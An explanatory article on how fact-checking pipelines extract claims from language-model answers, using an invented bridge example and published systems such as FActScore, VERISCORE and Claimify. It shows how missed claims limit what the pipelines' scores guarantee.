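# Claim extraction from language-model answers and the limit its recall sets on fact-checking guarantees

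## What a fact-checking pipeline does with a model's answer

Language models such as ChatGPT answer questions in prose that often mixes true statements with false ones. A fact-checking pipeline is a chain of programs, most of them language models, that checks such an answer against outside evidence. One program turns the answer into a list of short factual claims. Others look up evidence for each claim on the list, judge the claim against that evidence, and combine the judgments into a score or a set of marks on the text. Researchers use these pipelines to compare models, and developers use them to report error rates and build training data.

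A claim is a statement in an answer that evidence could show to be true or false. A program called the extractor lists the claims, and a second program, the verifier, judges them. Research papers also call a claim a "subclaim" or an "atomic fact", even though it may be false. The whole design is often called decompose-then-verify, as in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

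### Why pipelines work claim by claim

A checker could instead give one verdict on the whole answer or on each sentence, but a single verdict can't be right for every claim when some are true and others false, and even one sentence often contains both. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems of the time for short biographies and had people break the texts into claims. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

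Some earlier researchers added a "partly supported" label, but annotators may not agree on what counts as partly supported. Others counted a text as supported only if every claim in it was supported. Under that rule, a biography with two thirds of its claims supported scores zero, the same as one with a tenth supported.

Keeping claims short and limited to one event also helps with search, because a long assertion that ties several events together often doesn't make a usable query. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that checking complex assertions against Google results can fail because no relevant page comes back.

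### One answer, step by step

Take an invented answer about an invented bridge:

> The Harlow Bridge, designed by the engineer Ada Finch, opened in 1931 after four years of work. It probably cost about £2 million, which made it the most expensive bridge in the county. Many people find it beautiful. After it reopened in 1958, ferry traffic stopped.

The answer states eight claims:

1. Ada Finch designed the Harlow Bridge.
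2. Ada Finch was an engineer.
3. The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931.
4. The work took four years.
5. The bridge probably cost about £2 million.
6. That cost made it the most expensive bridge in the county.
7. The bridge reopened in 1958.
8. Ferry traffic stopped after the reopening.

Claim 5 counts despite the "probably", because a ledger showing £5 million would still be evidence against it. "Many people find it beautiful" is an opinion, so it is not on the list. A reader would also infer two things that the answer never states. The first is that the bridge closed before 1958, since only a closed bridge can reopen. The second is that the reopening ended the ferries. The last sentence gives only the order of events, but few people would read it as a coincidence.

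The number eight is partly a convention, because splitting has no clear endpoint, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Their example is a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags, which can be split into one claim per state and then further, into claims such as "California exists". Splitting stopped at eight claims about the bridge because going further would produce nothing that anyone would want to check.

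The pipeline first runs an extractor, which takes the answer, usually together with the question, and returns a list of claims. The extractor may itself work in several stages. The answer should entail every claim on the list, meaning that if the answer is true, the claim must be true too. "Opened in 1931 after four years of work" entails "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931". The last sentence of the answer does not entail that the reopening ended the ferries, because the ferry company might have gone bankrupt that year for unrelated reasons. Each claim must also make sense without the answer, so "it reopened" becomes "the Harlow Bridge reopened". Suppose the extractor returns six of the eight claims and leaves out claim 2 (Finch's profession) and claim 7 (the reopening in 1958).

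The pipeline then fetches evidence for those six. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia. Song and colleagues send the claim itself to Google Search and keep up to ten results. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a model write encyclopedia articles and then checks them, searches only by the subject's name, so an article's wording cannot influence which evidence the search returns. For the bridge, a search might return a county history and a few newspaper reports.

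Next, the verifier checks whether the evidence entails each claim. In VERISCORE, a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. Most claims that fail to be supported are not shown to be false. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results, they found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and the evidence was inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Song and colleagues merge the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) keeps them separate in its evaluations, with the labels true, false and not known. Suppose that for the Harlow Bridge the evidence supports five of the six listed claims, and that no source compares the costs of the county's bridges.

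The last step, aggregation, combines the separate verdicts into a statement about the answer. The most common method is to calculate the share of listed claims that the evidence supports, which here is five out of six, or 83%. A model's FActScore is this share averaged over its answers, excluding questions it declines to answer.

A developer can also count the answers that contain at least one error, which can give a quite different figure. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 12.7% of the model o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures are 4.5% and 4.8%. OpenAI reported that individual claims by its later GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct, but the model also makes many more claims. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that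 this raises the chance that at least one is false.

### From FActScore to current pipelines

FActScore started as a way to grade models. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one model listed the claims and another judged each one, in the better variants with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems tested, the best variant's average score came within two percentage points of the human score. Min and colleagues add that their estimator is not perfect on individual claims. Ranking models doesn't require it to be, because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out in the average, but a reader checking a single answer can't rely on that.

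Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It uses web search instead of Wikipedia and is aimed at topics beyond biography. It keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, but adds steps after extraction to clarify vague references and drop claims not worth checking. According to Song and colleagues, the filtering step also removed verifiable claims.

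VERISCORE is designed to extract only verifiable claims from the start, and in the VERISCORE paper, three human raters preferred its lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance step, and the raters complained mostly about clutter, such as the extracted claim "3.2 is a number". The result is therefore good evidence that VERISCORE's lists are cleaner, but much weaker evidence about what either list missed.

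A lot of the work since then has aimed at efficiency. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two examples: VeriFastScore, which trains a small model to extract and verify claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact, which skips the evidence search for claims that a model can already judge with high confidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse. The basic design has stayed the same. The four factuality methods in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) differ in their evidence and in how finely they split the text, but all of them list claims and then check them. *Stick to What You Know* uses the same kind of pipeline both to produce training data and to score the trained models.

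The lists have become more selective. FActScore's extractor tried to break down everything, while *LLMpedia* asks for at most ten claims per article and tells the extractor to avoid hedged statements, a rule that would exclude the "probably" in the Harlow Bridge's price.

AI companies use the design as well. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, o3 listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the question. Further runs of o3 then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web up to three times per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The test questions included FActScore's biographies, and the scores show how far models have come. In 2023 Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's claims. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in the same card, gives gpt-5-thinking an error rate of 3.7%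 on biography questions without web access. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, since human annotators with Wikipedia produced the first and a model with a web browser the second.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, for conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, whether the new model's answer contains any error. This is harder to measure than an average over many claims, because a single claim the checker overlooked can make a "no errors" verdict wrong, while a few overlooked claims can leave the average nearly unchanged.

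### Two different things called recall

Precision and recall are standard measures for any process that selects items. Precision is the share of the items it returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have returned that it did return. In fact-checking, "recall" can refer either to the model that wrote the answer or to the extractor that listed its claims, which causes confusion.

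FActScore measures the precision of the model's writing. Min and colleagues say they leave aside recall, by which they mean coverage of the topic. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that scores high on precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A better name for this coverage is answer completeness, the share of the relevant facts about a topic that an answer states. In *LongRecall*, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025) measure it as the share of facts in a reference text that the answer covers, and call it recall.

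For most open questions nobody has a full list of the relevant facts. SAFE therefore introduced a shortcut, which Song and colleagues adopted:

recall at K = min(1, S/K)

S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is a target count. An answer with K or more supported claims gets full marks, and one with fewer gets a proportion of them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts that a user wants. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models under test. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) rightly call such targets brittle. How much an answer should contain depends on the question and the detail the user wants, not on how much other models wrote. They instead build a reference list from retrieved documents.

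Extractor recall, unlike recall at K, is the share of the claims in an answer that appear on the extractor's list. It is measured against the answer alone, so computing it requires no knowledge of bridges. For the Harlow Bridge answer it is six out of eight, or 75%. The verifier found five supported claims, so with K set to 5, recall at K is min(1, 5/5), a perfect score, although two claims went unchecked. With K at 10, the score drops to 0.5. If both missing claims are true and the evidence supports them, a complete list would have raised the score to 0.7, so the extractor accounts for part of the shortfall. A paper can therefore report high "recall" with an extractor that misses claims, or low "recall" with one that finds them all.

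Some work scores the extractor directly. *EAVer* compares the extracted claims with a prepared list of the claims in each answer and lowers the score for each listed claim that the extractor missed. Metropolitansky and Larson use "coverage" for a closely related property, which also requires the extracted claims to leave out unverifiable material.

### What the verdict covers

In the Harlow Bridge example, the pipeline never looked up the year 1958. If the bridge really reopened in 1961, the score is still 83%, and a copy of the answer annotated with the verdicts shows no warning at that sentence.

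Lists of extracted claims can omit statements made in the answer. *Claimify*, a Microsoft post about an extraction method of that name, gives an example in which a simple prompt extracted thirty claims from a GPT-4o answer on emerging markets. None included the answer's statement that inflation had caused severe economic hardship in Argentina.

The rest of the pipeline may not catch the omission. In OpenAI's published prompts for GPT-5, the model that checks the claims receives the full answer alongside each batch. The prompts include instructions for handling a listed claim that misstates the answer, but none to look for claims missing from the list. OpenAI also had people judge the claims extracted by a related grader, which it used on real ChatGPT conversations. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. This kind of review can expose wrong verdicts, but it can't reveal claims that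 the grader failed to extract.

The pipeline's verdict covers the claims on the list. The reader sees the prose.

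## How an extractor turns prose into a list of claims

An extractor first cuts the answer into sentences, selects the parts that evidence could confirm or refute, and works out what ambiguous phrases refer to. It then splits the remaining text into separate claims (decomposition) and rewrites each claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the answer (decontextualization). Some extractors use a separate prompt for each step, while others ask a language model to do everything at once. Microsoft's Claimify is the easiest to follow, because Metropolitansky and Larson gave most of these steps their own stage and published the full prompts.

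### Sentences and their surroundings

Claimify takes both the question and the answer as input. Ordinary software splits the answer into sentences and joins any fragment shorter than five characters, such as a list number, to the next sentence. A language model then processes the sentences one at a time. The model can't interpret "it" or "that year" without the surrounding text, so every prompt also includes the five preceding sentences. The selection prompt includes the five following sentences as well.

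Five sentences of context can be too few when the answer contains a long list. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a bullet point, "Investing in renewable energy sources". It is advice under the heading "steps businesses should take" but a claim in a list of things a particular company has done. From the sixth bullet onward, the five sentences no longer include the line that introduces the list.

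The Harlow Bridge answer is only four sentences long, so the model sees each sentence with everything that came before it.

### Selecting what evidence could settle

In the selection stage, the model decides whether the sentence contains at least one "specific and verifiable proposition". It can reject the sentence, pass it on unchanged, or return a trimmed version with only the verifiable part. The decision doesn't depend on whether the statement is true or relevant to the question. The instructions exclude advice, opinions and speculation, along with sentences that only introduce or sum up the sentences around them. In one published output, the model removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about an explosion spinning a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", but keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second.

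The model answers three times, with a little randomness in its output. If it finds something verifiable in the sentence at least twice, the sentence moves to the next step.

The extractor drops "Many people find it beautiful" at this point and keeps the first and last sentences of the bridge answer unchanged. The second sentence is harder to classify because it says the bridge "probably cost about £2 million". The prompt's example of speculation, "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare", is about the future, whereas a guess about what a bridge cost in 1931 could be checked against an old ledger. The instructions don't directly address hedged statements about the past. Suppose that two of the three runs keep the sentence.

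### Resolving ambiguity, or dropping the sentence

Next, the model checks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity is uncertainty about what a word or phrase refers to, as with "they" or "next year". Structural ambiguity arises when the grammar allows more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson use a sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. It could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", most readers couldn't tell which reading was meant.

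The model has to apply the same test, judging whether a group of readers shown the question and the context would probably agree on the meaning. If they would, it rewrites the sentence with that meaning spelled out. Vague wording and missing full names don't count as ambiguity.

If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. In one published example, a sentence citing CNN says that solar power emits no greenhouse gas and could dominate the US grid "as early as 10 years from now". The model could not determine which year "now" was, or whether the forecast came from CNN or from the writer. The statement about greenhouse gas had neither problem, but Claimify dropped it with the rest of the sentence. The rule keeps misreadings off the list but also removes some claims that nobody would have misread. As in selection,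 a sentence continues only if two of three runs classify it as clear enough.

In the bridge answer, "it" becomes "the Harlow Bridge". The answer doesn't name the county, but readers would agree that "the county" means the one where the bridge stands. The last sentence also passes, but only because the bridge is the answer's only subject. If the answer had also described a Harlow railway station, "after it reopened in 1958" might have referred to either one, and Claimify would have discarded the statement about the ferries along with the ambiguous clause.

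### From sentence to claims

The last prompt covers decomposition and most of the decontextualization. The model receives the clarified sentence and the text before it. It restates the sentence as a string of separate assertions, estimates how many claims to expect, and then lists them. Finally, it revises the list as if each claim will go to a different fact-checker who sees nothing else, adding in square brackets whatever that person would need.

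The brackets usually hold information that the question or the context implies but the sentence doesn't state. For example, if the question is about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains the sentence "John has called for peace", Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Readers can then see which parts the model inferred, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider inherently less reliable.

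The prompt also requires the extractor to keep attributions. If a sentence states that John highlights the importance of transparent communication, the claim is that John highlights it. "Transparent communication is important" would be a different claim, which evidence could hardly settle.

For the Harlow Bridge, the run imagined in the previous section would end with this list:

- Ada Finch designed the Harlow Bridge.
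- The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931.
- The work [on the Harlow Bridge] took four years.
- The Harlow Bridge probably cost about £2 million.
- The cost of the Harlow Bridge made it the most expensive bridge in the county [where it stands].
- Ferry traffic [at the Harlow Bridge] stopped after the bridge reopened.

Finch's profession and the 1958 reopening were still in their sentences after selection and disambiguation, and were dropped only in this last step. The instructions don't exclude them, and one of the prompt's worked examples lists "MiniMax is a technology company" as a separate claim, which is the same sort of detail as "the engineer Ada Finch". But a language model doesn't follow its examples every time, and Claimify has no later stage that compares the finished list with the sentence.

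### One prompt or several

SAFE, the web-search successor to FActScore, orders the steps differently. In the first prompt, the model sees one sentence with no surrounding text and lists all the facts in it. In the second, it takes each resulting claim, together with the whole answer, and replaces vague references such as pronouns. In a further prompt, it judges whether the claim is worth checking. SAFE needs the second step because a search query has to name what the claim is about. FActScore could skip it because it compared every claim about a person with that person's Wikipedia article. The extra steps are slow. Song and colleagues report that 100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4 when they ran the steps one after another.

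Song and colleagues' own method, VERISCORE, needs only one prompt per sentence. The prompt contains the user's question, followed by the marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after. The model returns either a list of claims or a statement that there are none. It follows a definition from linguistics, in which a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. The number of claims varies widely with the kind of text, as it should. Song and colleagues found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, compared with 0.03 in its short stories.

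DnD, short for "decomposition and decontextualization", also uses a single prompt. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (*DnDScore*, 2024) designed it to return two versions of every claim, a short one and one with the context added. The prompt has no instructions for sentences without factual content.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran all four methods with the same model, GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

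| Method | Text shown with the sentence | What it extracts | Sentences that yielded a claim | Claims in total | Claims that the answer entails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | five sentences before; five after in selection only | verifiable content | 58.3% | 12,533 | 99.0% |
| VERISCORE | up to three before, one after | verifiable content | 40.4% | 7,475 | 99.2% |
| SAFE | none at first, then the whole answer | everything | 98.7% | 24,185 | 96.6% |
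| DnD | the paragraph | everything | 96.5% | 29,036 | 89.1% |

In the same answers, human annotators found a factual claim in about 63% of sentences. SAFE and DnD therefore list "claims" from a great many sentences that contain none. VERISCORE has the opposite problem and skips many that do. (How much each method captured is the subject of a later section.)

GPT-4o produced the entailment figures in the last column. It disagreed with human labels on 5 of 80 claims, so its errors are unlikely to account for DnD's failure rate of one in nine. The most common errors across the methods were invalid inferences and facts from outside the answer. For example, one extracted claim referred to "NASA's Curiosity rover" although the answer didn't mention NASA. Because the added detail is true, a verifier can confirm it even though it wasn't part of the answer.

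Filtering can also come last. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from 170 answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Their five-step prompt splits sentences, resolves references, restores missing links of time, cause and comparison, adds context, and finally checks whether each claim is verifiable. It produced an average of 11.3 claims per answer. Human annotators still classed 175 of the 1,913 claims, about 9%, as impossible to evaluate, for instance because they were opinions or statements about the wording itself. The extractor was a small model with eight billion parameters, and a stronger one might have filtered better.

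### Whole answers, exact copies and limits on length

An extractor can also read the entire answer at once. This takes only one call to the model, and a pronoun in the last paragraph is no harder to resolve than one in the first. HallDetect, a system built to run on a single consumer graphics card, works this way. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) differs from Claimify's in two other ways.

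The first is that the model must copy each claim exactly as the answer states it, even if the claim looks wrong or contradicts another one. A model that rewrites a claim may correct it from its own knowledge. If an answer said the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and the extractor wrote "1889", the verifier would receive a true claim and miss the error.

But copying sentences exactly conflicts with decontextualization. The prompt specifies "standalone sentences exactly as stated", and a sentence such as "It probably cost about £2 million" can't stand alone without replacing "It". Oukelmoun and colleagues name unresolved pronouns as the main bottleneck in their pipeline, because a verifier may match the pronoun to the wrong thing and report a false contradiction. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise because they separate the added words from the original ones, though the model can still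 change the words outside the brackets.

The second feature is a limit on the number of claims:

maximum = min(10, 4 × number of sentences)

The extractor may list up to eight claims from a two-sentence answer and up to ten from a longer one. All eight claims about the Harlow Bridge would fit within this limit. The 2023 ChatGPT biographies described earlier averaged 35 claims, so even a perfect extractor with this limit would have listed fewer than a third of them. *LLMpedia* has the same maximum of ten for a whole encyclopedia article. A limit keeps the amount of verification work predictable, and it may do little harm with the short summaries that HallDetect mostly handles. With longer answers, the model lists only a sample of the claims, and nobody has specified how it should choose them.

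### Why splitting has no natural end

The plastic bag example in the previous section, which ended with "California exists", makes it doubtful that there is a smallest possible claim for a good extractor to find, even though the word "atomic" suggests one. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) turned to philosophy for a clearer rule about when to stop splitting claims. Bertrand Russell held that an atomic fact consists of one thing having a property, or of a relation between things. A later theory of meaning, neo-Davidsonian semantics, treats events as things too. Together, these ideas split "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931" into three parts: there was an opening, which is useless to a fact-checker; the thing that opened was the Harlow Bridge; and the opening took place in 1931.

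In practice, the theory produced finer lists. The researchers split 21 example sentences by hand along these lines and put some of them in a prompt. On the same set of machine-written biographies, this prompt yielded an average of 42.3 claims that the source sentence supported, compared with about 32 for FActScore's prompt and 20.0 for the coarsest prompt in the comparison.

Even so, none of the methods split "April 29, 1980" into month, day and year when given a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death. The researchers had also decided in advance not to count existence as a property, which keeps "California exists" off the list. The examples in the prompt seem to affect where splitting stops more than the instructions do. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples produced identical lists for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

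Some statements can't be split without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite an assertion that the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct and not used for political disagreements. Splitting it loses the historical claim that Johnson's impeachment established this principle, and leaves "The impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent", which conveys very little, and "Impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct", which is an opinion.

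Where an extractor stops splitting also affects the score. The Harlow Bridge answer scored 83%, with five of six listed claims supported. Splitting "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1931" into "The Harlow Bridge opened" and "The opening was in 1931" raises the score to six out of seven, or 86%, without changing the answer. Real extractors make similar splits. From one text, SAFE produced four claims saying that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

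Metropolitansky and Larson leave atomicity out of their evaluation, partly because earlier studies suggest that finer splitting doesn't consistently improve fact-checking. That seems right. A claim should be small enough that readers can tell from a "false" verdict where the error is, but still large enough for a search to find evidence. The right size depends on the text and on what the verdict is for.

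### Keeping details attached

Splitting also separates facts from the details that make them true. Suppose an answer gives France's population as 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VERISCORE would keep this as one claim, so the whole claim would fail even if only the year were wrong.

Some extractors store each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object instead of a sentence, such as (France, has population of, 64.5 million). RefChecker, an earlier system, needs two more triples for the year and the exclusion, each with the awkward subject "France's population of 64.5 million". *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the first triple and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers. The verifier receives everything together but can mark a single part as wrong. The triple and its two qualifiers count as three separate units, so a wrong year makes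 one of the three wrong.

They tested the three systems on 200 long GPT-4 answers about subjects from business to virology, with a language model as judge. The judge found that the text entailed 98.5% of TriQua's claims, 97.0% of VERISCORE's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. Bare triples therefore work less well for abstract material. The judge also found that 98.0% of VERISCORE's claims made sense by themselves, compared with 95.4% of TriQua's and 91.3% of RefChecker's. VERISCORE may have scored highest here partly because it adds too much, since Liu and colleagues noticed that it sometimes supplied context that was not in the answer.

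DnD gives the verifier each short claim paired with its decontextualized version, and the verifier judges only the short one, using the long one to understand it. If decontextualization turns "He was a director" into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", a verifier that judges the long version may reject it because of the decade and never judge whether he was a director. Adding the context before splitting doesn't work well either, because each expanded sentence then yields the same background claim, such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", and one easy fact is counted several times.

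On one set of biographies, split into the same claims each time, Wanner and colleagues found 35.9% of claims supported when the verifier saw only the short versions, 47.7% when it saw only the long ones, and 51.6% when it saw the pairs. In one case they use to illustrate the improvement, the long version gave a wrestler the real name of a different wrestler, and the verifier rejected that version when it saw nothing else. It accepted the harmless short claim, "He began his wrestling career", both alone and as part of the pair. They didn't compare the verdicts with human labels across the whole set, so the figures show that context strongly affects a verifier's verdicts, but not that the highest score is the most accurate.

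### Testing whether a claim has enough context

Metropolitansky and Larson argue against the usual way of judging decontextualization, which is to ask people whether they can understand a claim without seeing the answer. Anyone can understand their example, "John Smith supports government regulations", but it comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Smith's support for regulation clashed with the free-market views of the host, Jane Doe. A search for the claim alone might turn up Smith arguing against the regulation of AI or health care. The verifier would then mark the claim false, although the evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

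A claim can also seem to need a name when it can be checked without one. If a claim says that "the court" halted the Florida recount and secured George W. Bush's presidency, only one court fits, so the missing name would not affect the verdict.

They therefore test whether the missing context changes the outcome of the check. The test has three steps:

1. A language model writes the fullest version of the claim that the question and the surrounding text allow. For John Smith, this adds the podcast episode and its topic. If there is nothing to add, the claim passes immediately.
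2. The pipeline searches for evidence twice, once with the original claim and once with the full version.
3. A verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If it finds the original claim supported, it also checks whether the original claim's evidence supports the full version.

A claim normally fails if only one of its two versions, the original and the full one, is judged supported. The exception is when the search for the full version finds no adequate evidence, but the evidence found for the original supports both. The original then passes, because it was the better search query.

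An extracted claim can also be faulty when both it and the original statement are supported. Suppose an answer calls Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of the administration's immigration policies, and the extractor writes "Miller has been described as an architect". A search may find a Miller who designs buildings. The extracted claim would then be marked "supported", as the original would be, but on evidence about a different person.

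Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to 49,791 claims, using Google and Bing. Claimify's claims passed in 80.6% of cases with Google and 80.5% with Bing. The other three methods scored between 78.2% and 79.3%. With Bing, the difference between Claimify and VERISCORE was not statistically significant.

About a fifth of the claims failed whichever extractor produced them, and the differences between extractors were much smaller than that. For Claimify with Google, the original claim and the full version received conflicting verdicts in 11.5% of cases. In another 7.9%, the verdicts agreed but the original claim's evidence didn't support the full version. Some of these failures are probably noise, since a search engine can return different pages for two wordings even when the added context is irrelevant. But the sample favoured the extractors, because it left out claims that the answer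 didn't entail.

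## Which claims extractors miss

In the Harlow Bridge example, Claimify lost two of the eight claims in its last step, although nothing in its instructions excluded them. Extractors also lose claims earlier, often because a rule in the prompt excludes them. Some causes of loss affect true and false claims about equally, while others mainly remove false ones. Published examples illustrate many of these causes, but researchers have measured the frequency of only a few.

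### Sentences dropped whole

Claimify's selection stage can wrongly reject a sentence as unverifiable. In one published output, it rejected a sentence stating that many archaeological discoveries in the 21st century had changed or challenged our understanding of human history. The stated reason was that the sentence was too general and only introduced the examples after it. But the sentence arguably also claims that there were many such discoveries. If an answer supports that claim with three minor finds, the verifier may confirm all three without checking whether there were many.

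Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often extractors skip sentences that humans labeled as containing a claim. Claimify skipped about 6% of these sentences and VERISCORE about 32%.

Other sentences pass selection but are then discarded because their meaning is unclear. One bullet point in a Copilot answer read "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Claimify couldn't determine whether Taniguchi made the announcement or the project, so it discarded the line. Both readings entail that someone announced a winning project on that date, but the pipeline never checks that claim.

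Claimify's coverage scores don't reflect this loss, because Metropolitansky and Larson excluded sentences that failed the ambiguity check. They also excluded invalid sentences, such as fragments, questions and references. Together, these exclusions removed 590 of 6,490 sentences. About 8% of the total, or roughly 520 sentences, were invalid, so only about 70, or around 1%, were excluded for ambiguity alone. The rule therefore seems to lose little on this kind of text.

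Extractors may miss claims in list items when they can't see the line that introduces the list, as with the advice about renewable energy in the previous section. Metropolitansky and Larson expect that more context would help with long lists, but they didn't test it. Their scores also wouldn't reflect some of these omissions. They give "Monitoring the conservation status of species that are at risk of extinction" as an example of an invalid sentence, because it isn't a full statement. Under a heading such as "The agency's duties include", it would be a claim that could be checked against evidence.

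### Hedged claims

Whether an extractor keeps "It probably cost about £2 million" depends on its prompt. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a system for maintaining technical documentation, includes a prompt for extracting claims from support answers. Under this prompt, the extractor should exclude hedges such as "possibly" but include diagnoses such as "the root cause is X". The two instructions conflict if an answer says that the root cause is possibly an expired certificate.

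*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses nearly the opposite rule. Its extractor should take the factual association behind a "may be" or "could be", which for the bridge would give "The Harlow Bridge cost about £2 million", but only if the claim is traceable to community consensus, documentation or reputable user reports. The extractor therefore has to guess, before any search, whether anyone else has made the claim. Hedged claims that the model invented are the most likely to fail this condition, even though they most need checking.

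A third option is to keep the hedge inside the claim. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) tell the extractor in *MedRAGChecker*, a system for checking biomedical answers, to write that a drug "may cause" a side effect if the answer puts it that way. This seems the best of the three rules because the verifier judges what the answer stated, and "causes" would need stronger evidence than "may cause". There seems to be no published count of the hedged claims that each rule loses.

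### Details lost within a sentence

An extractor can return a claim from the right sentence but leave out the detail that needs checking. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with a sentence about the 50 stars and 13 stripes on the American flag. If the extractor writes "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", it removes both numbers, so the verifier would approve the claim even if the answer had given 52 stars. Similarly, "The Harlow Bridge opened in the 1930s" would hide a wrong year within that decade.

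The flag example is invented, but something similar happened in their experiment. An answer stated that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. One extractor split this into two claims, "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical". Both could be true even if music had no effect on dopamine.

Merging claims causes a different problem. One of the extractors in MedRAGChecker turned an answer about ibuprofen into the single claim that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, can cause gastrointestinal bleeding and is unsuitable for people with renal failure. Ji and colleagues point out that the verifier can still confirm a merged claim if every part has support. However, in an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that the verifier tended to accept such composite claims on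 partial evidence. A false part may therefore get through unchecked even though the extractor included it.

Extractors sometimes drop a detail, such as Ada Finch's profession. *WiCE* (2023), an earlier study based on claims from Wikipedia, inspected 30 examples of automatic splitting by hand and found missing intermediate clauses in 16.7% of them and excessive splitting in 13.3%.

### Caps and silent corrections

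Besides its limit of ten claims, HallDetect stops extracting after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) or at the first blank line. If the model puts a blank line between claims, the list ends after the first one. Oukelmoun and colleagues don't measure how many claims any of these limits remove.

An extractor can also silently correct a false claim, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The prompts in HallDetect and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* both warn against this. *FactReasoner* (2025), another method for scoring long answers, tells the extractor that the text may contain errors and that it must not alter them. These warnings suggest that developers take the problem seriously, but they don't show how often it happens.

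Entailment scores give a rough ceiling on the rate of silent corrections, because an answer with the date 1899 does not entail a claim with the date 1889. GPT-4o judged that the answers failed to entail about 1% of Claimify's claims, and silent corrections could be at most part of that 1%. They could still hide a large share of the errors. If 5% of the claims in a set of answers are false, silent corrections could hide up to a fifth of those.

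An extractor model can miss a false claim by correcting it from memory instead of extracting it as written. These misses lower false-claim recall, which is the share of an answer's false claims that the extractor captures. The problem probably affects famous subjects most, since a model can't correct from memory a fact about an obscure one, such as the Harlow Bridge's opening date.

### What hand inspections find

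Reading the extracted lists alongside the answers can reveal missing claims if the inspector is looking for them. In MedRAGChecker, GPT-4.1 extracted claims from biomedical answers, and Ji and colleagues trained smaller models to reproduce its lists. They then inspected 50 of the smaller models' claim sets by hand and found over-splitting in 12, under-splitting in 8 and invented claims in 3.

They regard over-splitting as mostly harmless and call extraction a "solved step". The inspection suggests that invented claims are uncommon, but it can't show that omissions are also uncommon, because the analysis has no category for them.

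In one of the paper's examples, the answer states that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 2 diabetes and works by reducing glucose production in the liver. GPT-4.1's list, as printed, has only the claim about glucose production. The smaller model lists that same point twice, which Ji and colleagues classify as over-splitting. Neither list contains the claim that metformin is the first-line treatment, which is probably what a patient would care about most. Comparing the smaller model with GPT-4.1 can't reveal a claim that both missed.

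Missed claims are easier to notice when there are very many of them. Ji and colleagues left one model out of their main comparison partly because it produced only 1.19 claims per answer, while the others produced three to five.

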